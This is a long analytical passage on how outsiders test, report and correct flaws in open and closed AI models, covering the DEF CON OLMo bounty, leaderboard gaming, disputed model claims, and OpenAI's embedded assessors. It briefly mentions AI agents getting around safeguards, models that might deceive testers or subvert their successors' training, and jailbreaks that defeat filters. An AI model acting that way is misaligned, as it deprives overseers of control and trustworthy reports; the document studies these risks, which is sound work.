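The second test shows that published weights don't by themselves give participants control. Its multilingual part used two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B. By the formula in the previous section, Gemma needs about 65 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits, so it fits on one data-centre GPU. Kenya could have downloaded the model, but the reports don't mention any right for it to choose the models, set the measures or repeat the evaluation. To rerun the test, it would also have needed the roughly 6,000 translated prompts and Singapore's scoring tools.

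The scoring needed that kind of check because, in the test of agents, the models that graded the results disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on which model did the grading. In most categories of risk, the grading models were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No institute from India, where Telugu and Hindi are spoken, took part.

Adan and colleagues note that the tools worked worst for the people with the least control over them, but accept that the records can't show that one caused the other. The earlier multilingual test gives a reason to doubt a causal link, because the automatic grader's judgments differed from people's most often in Japanese, at 18.9%, although Japan had co-led that test. But Japan's institute had its own staff check the answers in Japanese and ran its own tests, so it was better able to find and investigate such errors.

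### What examiners miss

On Hugging Face, 1% of the models account for 99% of the downloads, according to research that Linåker and colleagues cite. One per cent of the site's two million models is 20,000, which is still far too many for examiners to test. Gray Swan's tracker has reports on 78 models, many of them closed. The most popular few hundred models probably account for much of the use, and other examiners test some that Gray Swan doesn't. Even so, a model can have thousands of users without anyone having published an independent safety test of it.

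Many of the less popular models are modified copies of famous ones. Testing the original gives some indication of a copy's knowledge but is a poor guide to its safeguards, which further training can remove. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Examiners also have trouble finding out where copies are used. Download counts don't show whether a model ended up in a school or on a hobbyist's laptop.

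Language coverage is just as uneven. AfroBench covered 64 African languages, more than any earlier benchmark, but Africa has well over 1,000. AfroBench adapts many of its tasks from English, so a low score may reflect a poor fit between the task and the language rather than a weakness in the model. Models also produce more harmful content in languages with little training data, according to research that Adan and colleagues cite, and standard safety tests rarely check for this.

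A test can also leave out harms that its designers don't encounter. Qhala's critique found that HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice, gave too little attention to tropical diseases and assumed Western clinical practice. The Kenyan authors proposed an alternative based on clinical guidelines but didn't run it on any model. Among the three multilingual safety projects in the study, Africans added risks they had defined themselves only in Kenya's fraud and phishing tasks.

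*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel et al., 2025) reports a similar gap. According to Adan and colleagues' summary, people from Africa, Asia, Latin America and other parts of the Global South are underrepresented among evaluators, and evaluation frameworks pay too little attention to them. A model that several governments have tested for hacking ability could therefore still have an undiscovered flaw that mainly affects Kiswahili speakers applying for loans.

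### When the most open models get the most scrutiny

Uneven attention also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose one developer publishes its model's weights and training data, and outsiders find 10 of the model's 20 serious flaws. A second developer publishes only weights, and outsiders find 4 of its model's 40 serious flaws. Judging by the known flaws, the public might choose the second model, which is worse.

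Olmo 3's data contains copied test questions, but outsiders can't search Kimi K3's data for the same fault. Much of the evidence about how data shapes a model comes from Olmo, Pythia and a few other fully open models.

Openness determines which tests outsiders can run, but a model's fame and apparent danger have more influence on whether anyone runs them. Two governments tested Kimi K3 within a week of its launch because it was powerful and Chinese, even though it was released without its training data. A fully open model from a small university group may get no outside examiners.

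Giving every model the same test removes much of the distortion. Gray Swan does this for behaviour and reports successful attacks as a share of attempts, so a model doesn't look worse just because more people attacked it. No equivalent test exists for training data that a developer keeps secret. A fair comparison would therefore have to list both the flaws outsiders found in each model and the checks they could not make.

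## How is a finding checked, reported and fixed?

In August 2024, people at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, could earn cash by reporting flaws in Ai2's open language model OLMo. Each flaw report had to be a documented argument that the model systematically fails to behave as its documentation says. Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how a panel from Ai2 and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research nonprofit, judged the reports.

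The panel's three criteria were whether the problem mattered (*significance*), whether the recorded prompts and answers supported the claim (*evidence*), and whether the behaviour conflicted with the model card (*consistency*).

The third criterion works only if the card makes claims about the model, so the organisers wrote a new card with deliberately ambitious ones. According to the card, OLMo suited all common uses of a language model, and a second model, WildGuard, would filter out harmful requests and answers. A developer that wants to avoid criticism has a reason to write a much vaguer card, because nobody can show that a model falls short of a claim the card doesn't make.

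### Why one bad answer was not enough

The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review. The most common reason was that the participant had given a single example of a known kind of failure, such as a disguised request that got past the filter. In ordinary software, one working attack proves that a vulnerability exists. But a language model fails some of the time even when its description is accurate, so one failure doesn't show that the description is wrong.

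Suppose that, according to a model card, a filter stops 98% of harmful requests. Even if that is true, someone who tries 100 such requests has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of getting at least one through. If ten of the 100 get through, the claim is probably false, because a filter that good would let ten or more through in only about one in 30,000 such tests. The tester also has to choose requests of the kind the claim covers and report all the results, including the requests the filter stopped. The software at DEF CON recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't show the panel only the failures.

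The rejections frustrated many participants, who were used to proving a point with a single attack. During the first day, the panel introduced a $50 award for interesting single examples and offered $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. The $50 award kept people interested but led them to mass-produce jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards. At the end of the day, the panel stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks and required that participants who used them demonstrate a more general failure.

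One security engineer earned $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid out. He began with single jailbreaks, won some small awards, and complained when the rules changed. He then built systematic cases that won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe he would not have progressed to systematic cases without both the small awards and the stricter rule. One person's experience is weak evidence for a payment scheme, but it shows that a skilled attacker may need help to write a useful flaw report.

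Another participant, a policy researcher, tested one of the uses that the model card implied and showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. Ai2 had already ruled out this use in a document that participants had not received, and the panel now ruled it out in the model card too. The model could still give the same advice, so the change helps only people who read the card and follow it.

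While judging reports, the panel also found a problem in how the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system sent it back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, rather than blocking it. This did not guarantee a refusal and made jailbreaks easier. Participants couldn't see this setting, so some apparent weaknesses in the models came from the connection between them. Anyone who downloads OLMo and sets up a filter differently may get different results, so a flaw report needs to record the filters and settings as well as the model version.

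The trial made little use of OLMo's openness. Most of the accepted reports came from people typing into a web page, which they could also have done with a closed model. McGregor and colleagues write that participants lacked, among other things, better tools for automated attacks, including attacks that use the weights.

Judging the reports also took a lot of work, since each needed something like a small peer review. The panel consulted legal experts and had to find out whether certain chemicals were dangerous. The panel could keep up partly because most participants had similar backgrounds and submitted similar reports. A model with millions of users would attract reports about medicine, local customs and many other subjects. McGregor and colleagues suggest that developers should consider prohibiting a use if they have nobody who can judge reports about it.

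### The accusation against Solar Open

At DEF CON, a panel could reject a weak claim before it caused damage. Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the South Korean company Sionic AI, went public without that kind of review. On 1 January 2026, he claimed that a rival company, Upstage, had derived its Solar Open 100B model from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

The charge was serious because Upstage was one of five teams in a government project to build Korean models from scratch. The first evaluation was due to start on 5 January and would eliminate a team. KoreaTechDesk reports that the science ministry required evidence that a team had started training from random weights and could trace the whole process. Reusing another model's trained weights would disqualify a team.

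Comparing weights can reveal that two models have a shared origin, but only if the comparison can distinguish related models from unrelated ones. Ko compared the LayerNorm weights, which rescale the values passing through each layer of a model. He found a cosine similarity of 96.8% in some parts. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum:

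cosine similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The problem is that LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and stay positive during training. Any two lists of positive numbers of similar size have a high cosine similarity. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, even though one rises and the other falls. Subtracting each list's average before comparing them gives the correlation, which here is −1, the lowest possible value.

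Ko's company, Sionic AI, later repeated the analysis with this correction and published the results as *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. It also added comparisons with INTELLECT-3, a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft developed independently.

| Models compared | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
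| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | INTELLECT-3 derived from GLM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The cosine figures for Microsoft's Phi come from the most similar layer, and Solar and GLM also reached 0.99 in their most similar layer. By the original method, Phi would have looked like a copy too. The corrected figures for Solar and GLM are similar to those for unrelated pairs. Sionic AI adds that LayerNorm weights are too small a part of a model to show on their own whether it was copied.

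Upstage answered the accusation on 2 January with a public session in Seoul. According to Digital Today, about 70 people from industry and government attended, and about 2,000 watched online. Kim Sung-hoon, Upstage's chief executive, presented training logs and checkpoints. They showed that the model's errors started large and gradually shrank, as one would expect when training starts from random weights. He also compared the two models' token vocabularies. Solar's had 196,000 entries, of which only about 80,000, or 41%, were also in GLM's. Related models usually share more than 70%, he said.

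One of Kim's arguments was poor. He said that the LayerNorm weights were about 0.0004% of Solar, so the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models. Ko had looked at only a tiny part of the model, but that doesn't show that the rest was different.

Ko apologised on 3 January. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he explained that he had wanted to alert the public quickly because the model was of national importance, and had done so before checking his analysis further. Better statistics had removed the reason for suspicion, and Upstage's training records had supported its account. Outsiders could have produced the statistics from public weights before anyone made an accusation, but only Upstage had the records.

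The ministry still planned another round of verification for Solar. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026) reports that on 15 January the ministry dropped a different team, Naver Cloud, for failing the independence requirement. The problem was the weights of Naver's encoder, which converts input into a form the rest of the model can use. So it was reasonable to suspect reused weights in this project, even though Ko's evidence against Solar was unsound.

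### What Reflection 70B could and could not do

The outsiders were right in an earlier dispute, which concerned a model called Reflection 70B. Matt Shumer, head of the startup OthersideAI, announced it on 5 September 2024 as the world's best open model. He had fine-tuned it from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and published high scores on several standard tests.

Two days later Artificial Analysis published a different result. VentureBeat's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of fraud* reported that its copy of Reflection scored well below the Llama model Shumer had built it from on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Shumer replied that something had gone wrong when he uploaded the weights, leaving a mixture of several models. He gave selected testers private access to a version that his side hosted.

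That version did better, though not as well as he had claimed. But Artificial Analysis could not tell which model it was testing. When new weights appeared on Hugging Face, they did much worse than the private version. In a statement that Enigrand reposted in *Third party evaluation on this so-called "LLM"*, Artificial Analysis asked why anyone would publish different weights from the ones that had done well. Users also found signs that the hosted version was sometimes passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude.

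Shumer later admitted that Reflection "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported", according to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024). In early October, Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI had supplied the training data, published an explanation. He had found a bug in the code that ran the tests, which mishandled replies from an outside service and inflated some scores. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) lists the original and revised results:

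| Test | Original score | Revised score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9 | 90.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91.0 | 89.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 79.7 | 70.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.2 | 95.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.1 | 87.6 |

The bug explains some of the inflated scores, but not why the first public weights did worse than the original Llama. Chaudhary released the weights, training data and test code so others could check his new figures.

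These files could not show what the hosted version had been running in September. Chaudhary denied that the hosted version had used Claude, although he could reproduce some of the suspicious answers. A Reddit user pointed out that he had had a month to train a new model to give such answers. That is speculation, but publishing a model in October can't disprove it. Outsiders could show that the public weights fell short because they had copies to test, but they had no copy of the hosted service.

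### Sharing tests and rankings

Reflection's developers had measured their model with their own faulty code. One safeguard is for everyone to use the same test software. Linåker and colleagues describe LM Evaluation Harness, a shared program for testing language models, as a product of community-led projects. Such a program presents the questions to every model in the same format and marks the answers by the same rules. Testers don't each have to write their own program, and when one fixes a bug, the others benefit. But until someone notices a bug, it affects everyone's results.

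The tests can also contain mistakes. Many coding tests describe to a model a problem that programmers have already fixed in real software, then run the project's own checks on the model's solution. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that these checks can be too strict because the programmers wrote them for one fix, so a model that solves the problem another way may still fail. OpenAI adds that AI models now make it much cheaper to find such mistakes.

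A public leaderboard saves more work, because readers can compare models without running any tests. After the Reflection affair, the Nvidia researcher Jim Fan argued that developers could easily manipulate standard tests. He recommended private tests or Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard now run by LM Arena. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. Visitors keep bringing new questions, so developers have no fixed list to prepare for.

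The Arena's ratings depend on who beat whom. In a common form of this calculation, the chance that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their ratings, *R*:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a 100-point lead raises the higher-rated model's chance to 64%.

In April 2025, Meta's new Llama 4 did very well on the Arena, but Meta had entered a special version tuned for conversation. People who downloaded Llama 4 got a different version. LM Arena said Meta should have made this clearer and promised to tighten its own policies.

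*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the problem went well beyond one model. The study examined 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. A few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

Choosing the best score from many versions of a model inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 identical models each receive a rating with a typical error of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues used simulations and their own private entries to show that choosing the best-scoring version raises a provider's rating. Some of the gain may be real, because a developer that tries different versions can find a better one, but readers who see only the best score can't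 tell how much.

Companies with closed models also got more data from the Arena. Singh and colleagues estimated each group's share from the number of votes involving its models:

| Recipient | Estimated share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| 83 open-weight models combined | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open models combined | 8.9% |

This data is valuable because a developer can train on it. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena questions. This shows that training on Arena data can make a model better at the kinds of question Arena visitors ask, though the gain on the live leaderboard may differ.

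The Arena had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to visitors without announcing it, and 64% of the removed models were open-weight or fully open. Comparing a removed model's rating with that of a model still on display can be misleading, because the removed model's rating is based only on old questions and old opponents, while the other's is updated with votes on new ones.

Singh and colleagues asked LM Arena to publish every score, limit private testing to perhaps three versions at a time, and announce when it removed a model. They also asked it to remove equal shares of open and closed models and to choose which models to show based on how uncertain their ratings were. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in these changes. They disclosed this, and much of their data was public.

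Promises of reform need checking too. In December 2024, after questions from Cohere, the Arena had committed to showing models at consistent rates, but the researchers still saw differences in those rates. An outsider can confirm that the Arena is following a new policy only if it publishes enough data to show how often each model appears and which scores the Arena has withheld.

### Who can correct a confirmed flaw

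A confirmed flaw still has to reach someone who can fix it. Users of open models post problems on GitHub, Hugging Face, Discord, Slack, Reddit and mailing lists, according to Linåker and colleagues. A developer might watch two of these places and miss a good report on a third. The right recipient also depends on where the fault lies, and a correction in one place may leave the problem untouched elsewhere:

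| Where the fault lies | Who can correct it | What the correction may not reach |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Developer | People who have already read the old card |
| Filter or settings around the model | Whoever runs that system | Other people's systems |
| Original weights | Developer, by releasing a new version | Existing downloads and models made from them |
| Fine-tuning of a modified copy | Whoever modified it | Further copies made from that one |
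| Test or grading code | Its maintainers | Scores already in circulation |

The original weights are the hardest to fix, because the developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded and may not know who has them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a correction works only if the people using those copies adopt it.

Modified copies need extra work. When someone fine-tunes a model, the result is the original weights plus a set of changes:

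modified model = original weights + changes from fine-tuning

If the developer later releases corrected weights, anyone who has modified the original model will lose their changes by switching to the new version. The safest course is to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected model. It takes less computing to add the difference between the original and corrected weights to the modified copy. But the correction and the fine-tuning may interfere with each other, so someone has to test the result, which probably won't happen if the copy's maker has moved on to another project.

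Tse and colleagues work at Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models, and at Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. They want companies that adapt, host or use models to have their own procedures for managing risk. They also see websites such as Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope as the natural place for some controls once the developer has lost its own. It would help if these sites warned everyone who had published a copy of a flawed model. However, Tse and colleagues cite research showing that restrictions on a model's use don't reliably carry over to modified versions uploaded by others, and warnings could also fail to reach the people who publish those versions. Researchers are developing methods to identify which original a copy came from, but people who want to hide the connection can defeat these methods with some effort.

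The law does not yet settle who is responsible when someone modifies an open model and the modified model causes harm, and Tse and colleagues treat the question as open. They are right that a developer can't supervise every copy, but Z.ai would also benefit from rules that place more of the responsibility on others. A developer should at least be responsible for flaws that were already in the weights it published, since nobody who downloaded the weights could have prevented those flaws.

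### Proposals for coordinated disclosure

LAION said Stanford should have told it about the illegal images before telling the public. Security researchers call this practice coordinated disclosure. Delaying the public announcement is useful because many users can install the repair by the time attackers read about the flaw.

Delaying disclosure of a flaw achieves less when a model's weights are open. The developer can prepare a new version in private, but can't repair the copies people already have. Publishing the details gives attackers instructions that will work on those copies for as long as they stay in use, while secrecy leaves their users unaware of the danger. A reasonable compromise is to announce early which models have the flaw and how to reduce the risk, and to withhold working attacks for longer. This is harder when the flaw can't be described without showing how to exploit it.

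The DEF CON event was a practical test of a coordinated disclosure scheme that Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee had proposed earlier in 2024. Based on that experience, McGregor and colleagues recommend a standard report template and a way for people to label answers as safe or unsafe. They also want a public database of flaws, like the US government's National Vulnerability Database for software. Seeing earlier reports would help people write better ones and avoid duplicates. McGregor and colleagues leave open what a developer should disclose, when, and what it must fix.

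*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) makes three broader proposals. The first is standard flaw reports and rules of conduct for researchers. The second is reporting programmes that accept more than security flaws and protect honest researchers from legal action. The third is a shared system for sending a report to everyone the flaw might affect. This system matters most for open models, because one flaw may affect the developer, the makers of modified copies and several hosting companies. The same trick may also work on models from different developers.

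Progress on such a system appears limited. In 2026, Tse and colleagues still described the monitoring of released open-weight models as underdeveloped. They suggest sharing early warnings and responses to incidents, but say these indirect methods can't fully show what is happening to the copies.

Some developers have begun to look for flaws before they publish a model's weights. Tse and colleagues describe Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The company first let selected security partners test the model, then offered wider access through an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A flaw that testers report during the first two stages can still be fixed for everyone, because the developer still controls the weights. But the developer chooses the first testers and can publish the weights before fixing everything they found.

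### When reports arrive faster than repairs

Even a good reporting system can't help if nobody has time to fix the flaws. AI tools have already created this problem in ordinary software. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws its models have found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports on a critical review of the ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4% of the total were marked as fixed.

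Maintainers may not have ignored the other 96%, since some reports may have been recent and some repairs may not yet have appeared in the ledger. But if a project receives 50 valid reports a week and can repair ten, its backlog grows by 40 a week, and better tools for finding flaws will make it grow faster.

Flaws in models are usually harder to fix than flaws in software, so a similar flood of reports could leave the developer of an open model even further behind. A report that only describes a bad answer leaves the developer to find the cause, retrain the model and check that retraining hasn't caused other problems. A more useful report includes a test that others can rerun, lists the affected versions and, if possible, suggests a correction that the examiner has already tried on the public weights.

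## Can a closed model get the same scrutiny?

A closed model is easier to correct than an open one, but outsiders have a harder time finding its flaws, and a developer who dislikes their questions can close their accounts.

Outsiders also know little about how the developer made the model. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI zero for disclosing how it acquired its training data. OpenAI had described the data for its o3 and o4-mini models in terms that could fit almost any large model: public material from the internet, material from partners, and information from users, human trainers and researchers.

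### Alternatives to publishing the weights

Seger and colleagues argued in 2023 that developers could get many of the benefits of openness with less risk. A developer can give selected auditors deeper access than the public has. It can offer a research interface, which runs experiments on the model and returns the results but not the weights. It can release a model in stages, starting with a small group, or pay bounties to people who report flaws.

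All of these now exist in some form. OpenAI says it has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and that the tests of GPT-5 covered deception, hacking and the planning of laboratory work. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply to test its next models before release.

Research interfaces are the least developed. NDIF lets researchers record and change the internal activity of large open models, and a company could offer something similar for a closed one. But even invited evaluators often get only black-box access, sometimes with the reasoning the model writes before it answers, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

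Staged release has become more common for models that are good at hacking. Anthropic shared its Mythos model with selected partners in April 2026, and OpenAI later released GPT-5.6 to a small group first. The Information reported that the US government had asked OpenAI to do this and was approving customers one at a time. These partners may notice flaws, but they mostly want to use the model and have little reason to publish what they find.

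OpenAI also runs a bounty programme for security flaws, which excluded jailbreaks and harmful answers when it started in 2023. A separate bounty in 2025 covered them, offering $25,000 for a single prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. OpenAI chose the participants and had them sign a non-disclosure agreement, so they could not publish their results themselves.

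| | Open release | Selected auditors | Research interface | Staged release | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question? | The examiner | The auditor, within an agreed scope | The researcher, within what the interface allows | Each early user | Mostly the developer |
| What can they see? | Weights, and sometimes training data | Whatever the developer grants, possibly including training records | Outputs and some internal values | Usually outputs only | Usually outputs only |
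| Who may publish? | Anyone | The auditor, often after the developer's review | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms | Often only the developer |
| Does testing come before release? | Not by the public | It can | It can | Yes, before wide release | It can |
| Can the developer withdraw access? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can the developer undo the release? | No | Yes, if the weights stay private | Yes, if the weights stay private | Yes, until it publishes the weights | Yes, if the weights stay private |

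Withdrawing a closed model doesn't repair any harm that people have already done with it, but it does stop them from using it again.

### What invited testers usually get

Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels, according to how much of the model and how much information about it the evaluators receive:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be enough |
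|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A very large jump, or a release that depends on the result |

Grey-box access gives an evaluator a limited view of a model's internals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. Those probabilities allow a more precise measurement than counting its answers.

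Outside evaluators may also have little time. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator would need at least six people to do as much work in that time as the team did in the UK sandbagging game.

Deeper access carries risks for the developer. An evaluator who sees those probabilities may be able to work out details of the model's design, and one who learns how to defeat its filters could leak the method. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with precautions that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, logs of what each auditor opened, and rooms where auditors read documents on site. These precautions take staff time, which may be why developers often skip them.

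Invited testers can find something important even in a short test. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that experts at the UK institute found a universal jailbreak in six hours, meaning a method that got past OpenAI's safeguards generally rather than on one question. OpenAI released the model to the public anyway, relying on those safeguards to block dangerous hacking requests. Transformer complains that outsiders have no way of knowing whether the safeguards are now good enough, so the public has to take OpenAI's word about the repair.

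The developer can also decide what counts as a useful finding. In 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, to review how the company had tested it. According to METR (2025), OpenAI would consider only recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk, concerned better or additional tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It disclosed these limits, and unlike any review of published weights, its review took place while OpenAI could still change its mind.

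A developer can also usually read the questions that testers send to its servers, and could train its next model on them. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this. Google DeepMind staff write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", and expect this to matter most for hacking tests and evaluations by governments. Someone who tests a downloaded model gets the same privacy without a special system.

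### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies called for pacing the development of the most advanced models. They proposed to start by embedding outside evaluators in the companies, with access like an employee's, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do this, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

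OpenAI was already facing questions about how it treated outside investigators. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had audited a case in which OpenAI agents got around safeguards. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked whether OpenAI had denied the auditors information and why it had provided data for only a limited period. Outsiders can't answer these questions without records that only OpenAI holds, though the questions themselves aren't evidence that OpenAI hid anything.

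On 22 September, OpenAI published its principles for outside assessments. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that assessors should be able to challenge the company's assumptions and reach their own conclusions. The principles also give developers time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

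Apollo has the broadest task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms. OpenAI's announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz, turns this into four claims for Apollo to test:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
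- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and it also expects to test the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its models.

Goodfire will study models' internal activity during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

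Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed published terms. Transluce staff will spend six weeks, starting in early December, checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They get access to raw chains of thought (the unedited reasoning a model writes before answering) and to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

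An examiner who has only the published weights of Kimi K3 can't see what Moonshot's monitors recorded during training, or how the model behaved when Moonshot's own staff used it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such evidence is essential. It argues that testing the final version is not enough, because a misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs.

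### What the assessors may publish

Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. If the removals affected its conclusions, Transluce may say so. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that OpenAI's executives haven't resolved.

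Under a stricter rule, Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI has not released. If it finds that an internal model deceives its testers, the committee will know but the public won't, even though Apollo expects some of the worst risks to appear during internal use.

Apollo plans two reports, one on training and one on its other three subjects. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence, but can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a month. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't find records of it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how that limits its conclusions.

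These rights to explain what is missing are useful because readers can give less weight to a report if they know it has large gaps. But the evidence is still missing, and a second team can't repeat the work unless OpenAI gives it access.

### Apollo's complaint

Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about the assessment's scope. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote in early December that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and objected to Apollo trying to influence the decision during talks. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes both.

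Both statements could be accurate. OpenAI had divided Apollo's work into stages and promised "selected" models and training checkpoints for the first stage, without saying how many. Chen's word "initial" suggests that more access might follow, but Meinke evidently understood the offer as covering the whole assessment. Outsiders can't tell who is right without the written agreement.

The scope matters because Apollo has to test the claim that training did not reward subversion. One clear example of training that did would refute the claim, but finding none in one part of one model's training would do little to confirm it. Suppose training has ten parts and one of them rewards subversion. An assessor who sees a single part, picked at random, has a 10% chance of seeing that one. If the developer picks the part, the chance depends on what the developer already knows. Examining training also can't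 show whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, which is another of the four claims.

Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, concluded in a memo that the access was not enough to assess the claims. It added that OpenAI's November announcement had already fallen short of Altman's promise. Other safety researchers had said much the same in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The critics are right about the limits of the access, which Transluce itself says isn't comparable to an employee's.

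Apollo could at least complain in public, because it had insisted on an agreement that lets it explain the conditions and limits of its work. A less established group that hoped for another invitation might have kept quiet.

### Minimum conditions for outside assessors

Disputes like this are easier to judge if assessors agree in advance on what they need. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside assessments. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

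Charnock and colleagues quote the condition on access as "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", so the access needed depends on what is being tested. Someone testing whether a filter blocks requests for poisons may need only to send requests, but testing whether training rewarded deception requires the training records. By this standard, if Meinke's description is accurate and OpenAI offers nothing more, Apollo doesn't have sufficient access for most of its task.

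The weakness is the word "sufficient". Charnock and colleagues point out that the standard doesn't specify which kind of access each case requires, so a developer and an assessor can both claim to follow it and still disagree. They make the same criticism of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, where the term is "appropriate" access, and propose their three levels to make both more definite.

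A standard also can't create assessors, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. All four of OpenAI's assessors are working on whether its models behave as intended and whether anyone would notice if they didn't. This work is important, but it leaves out bias and mistakes in less widely spoken languages.

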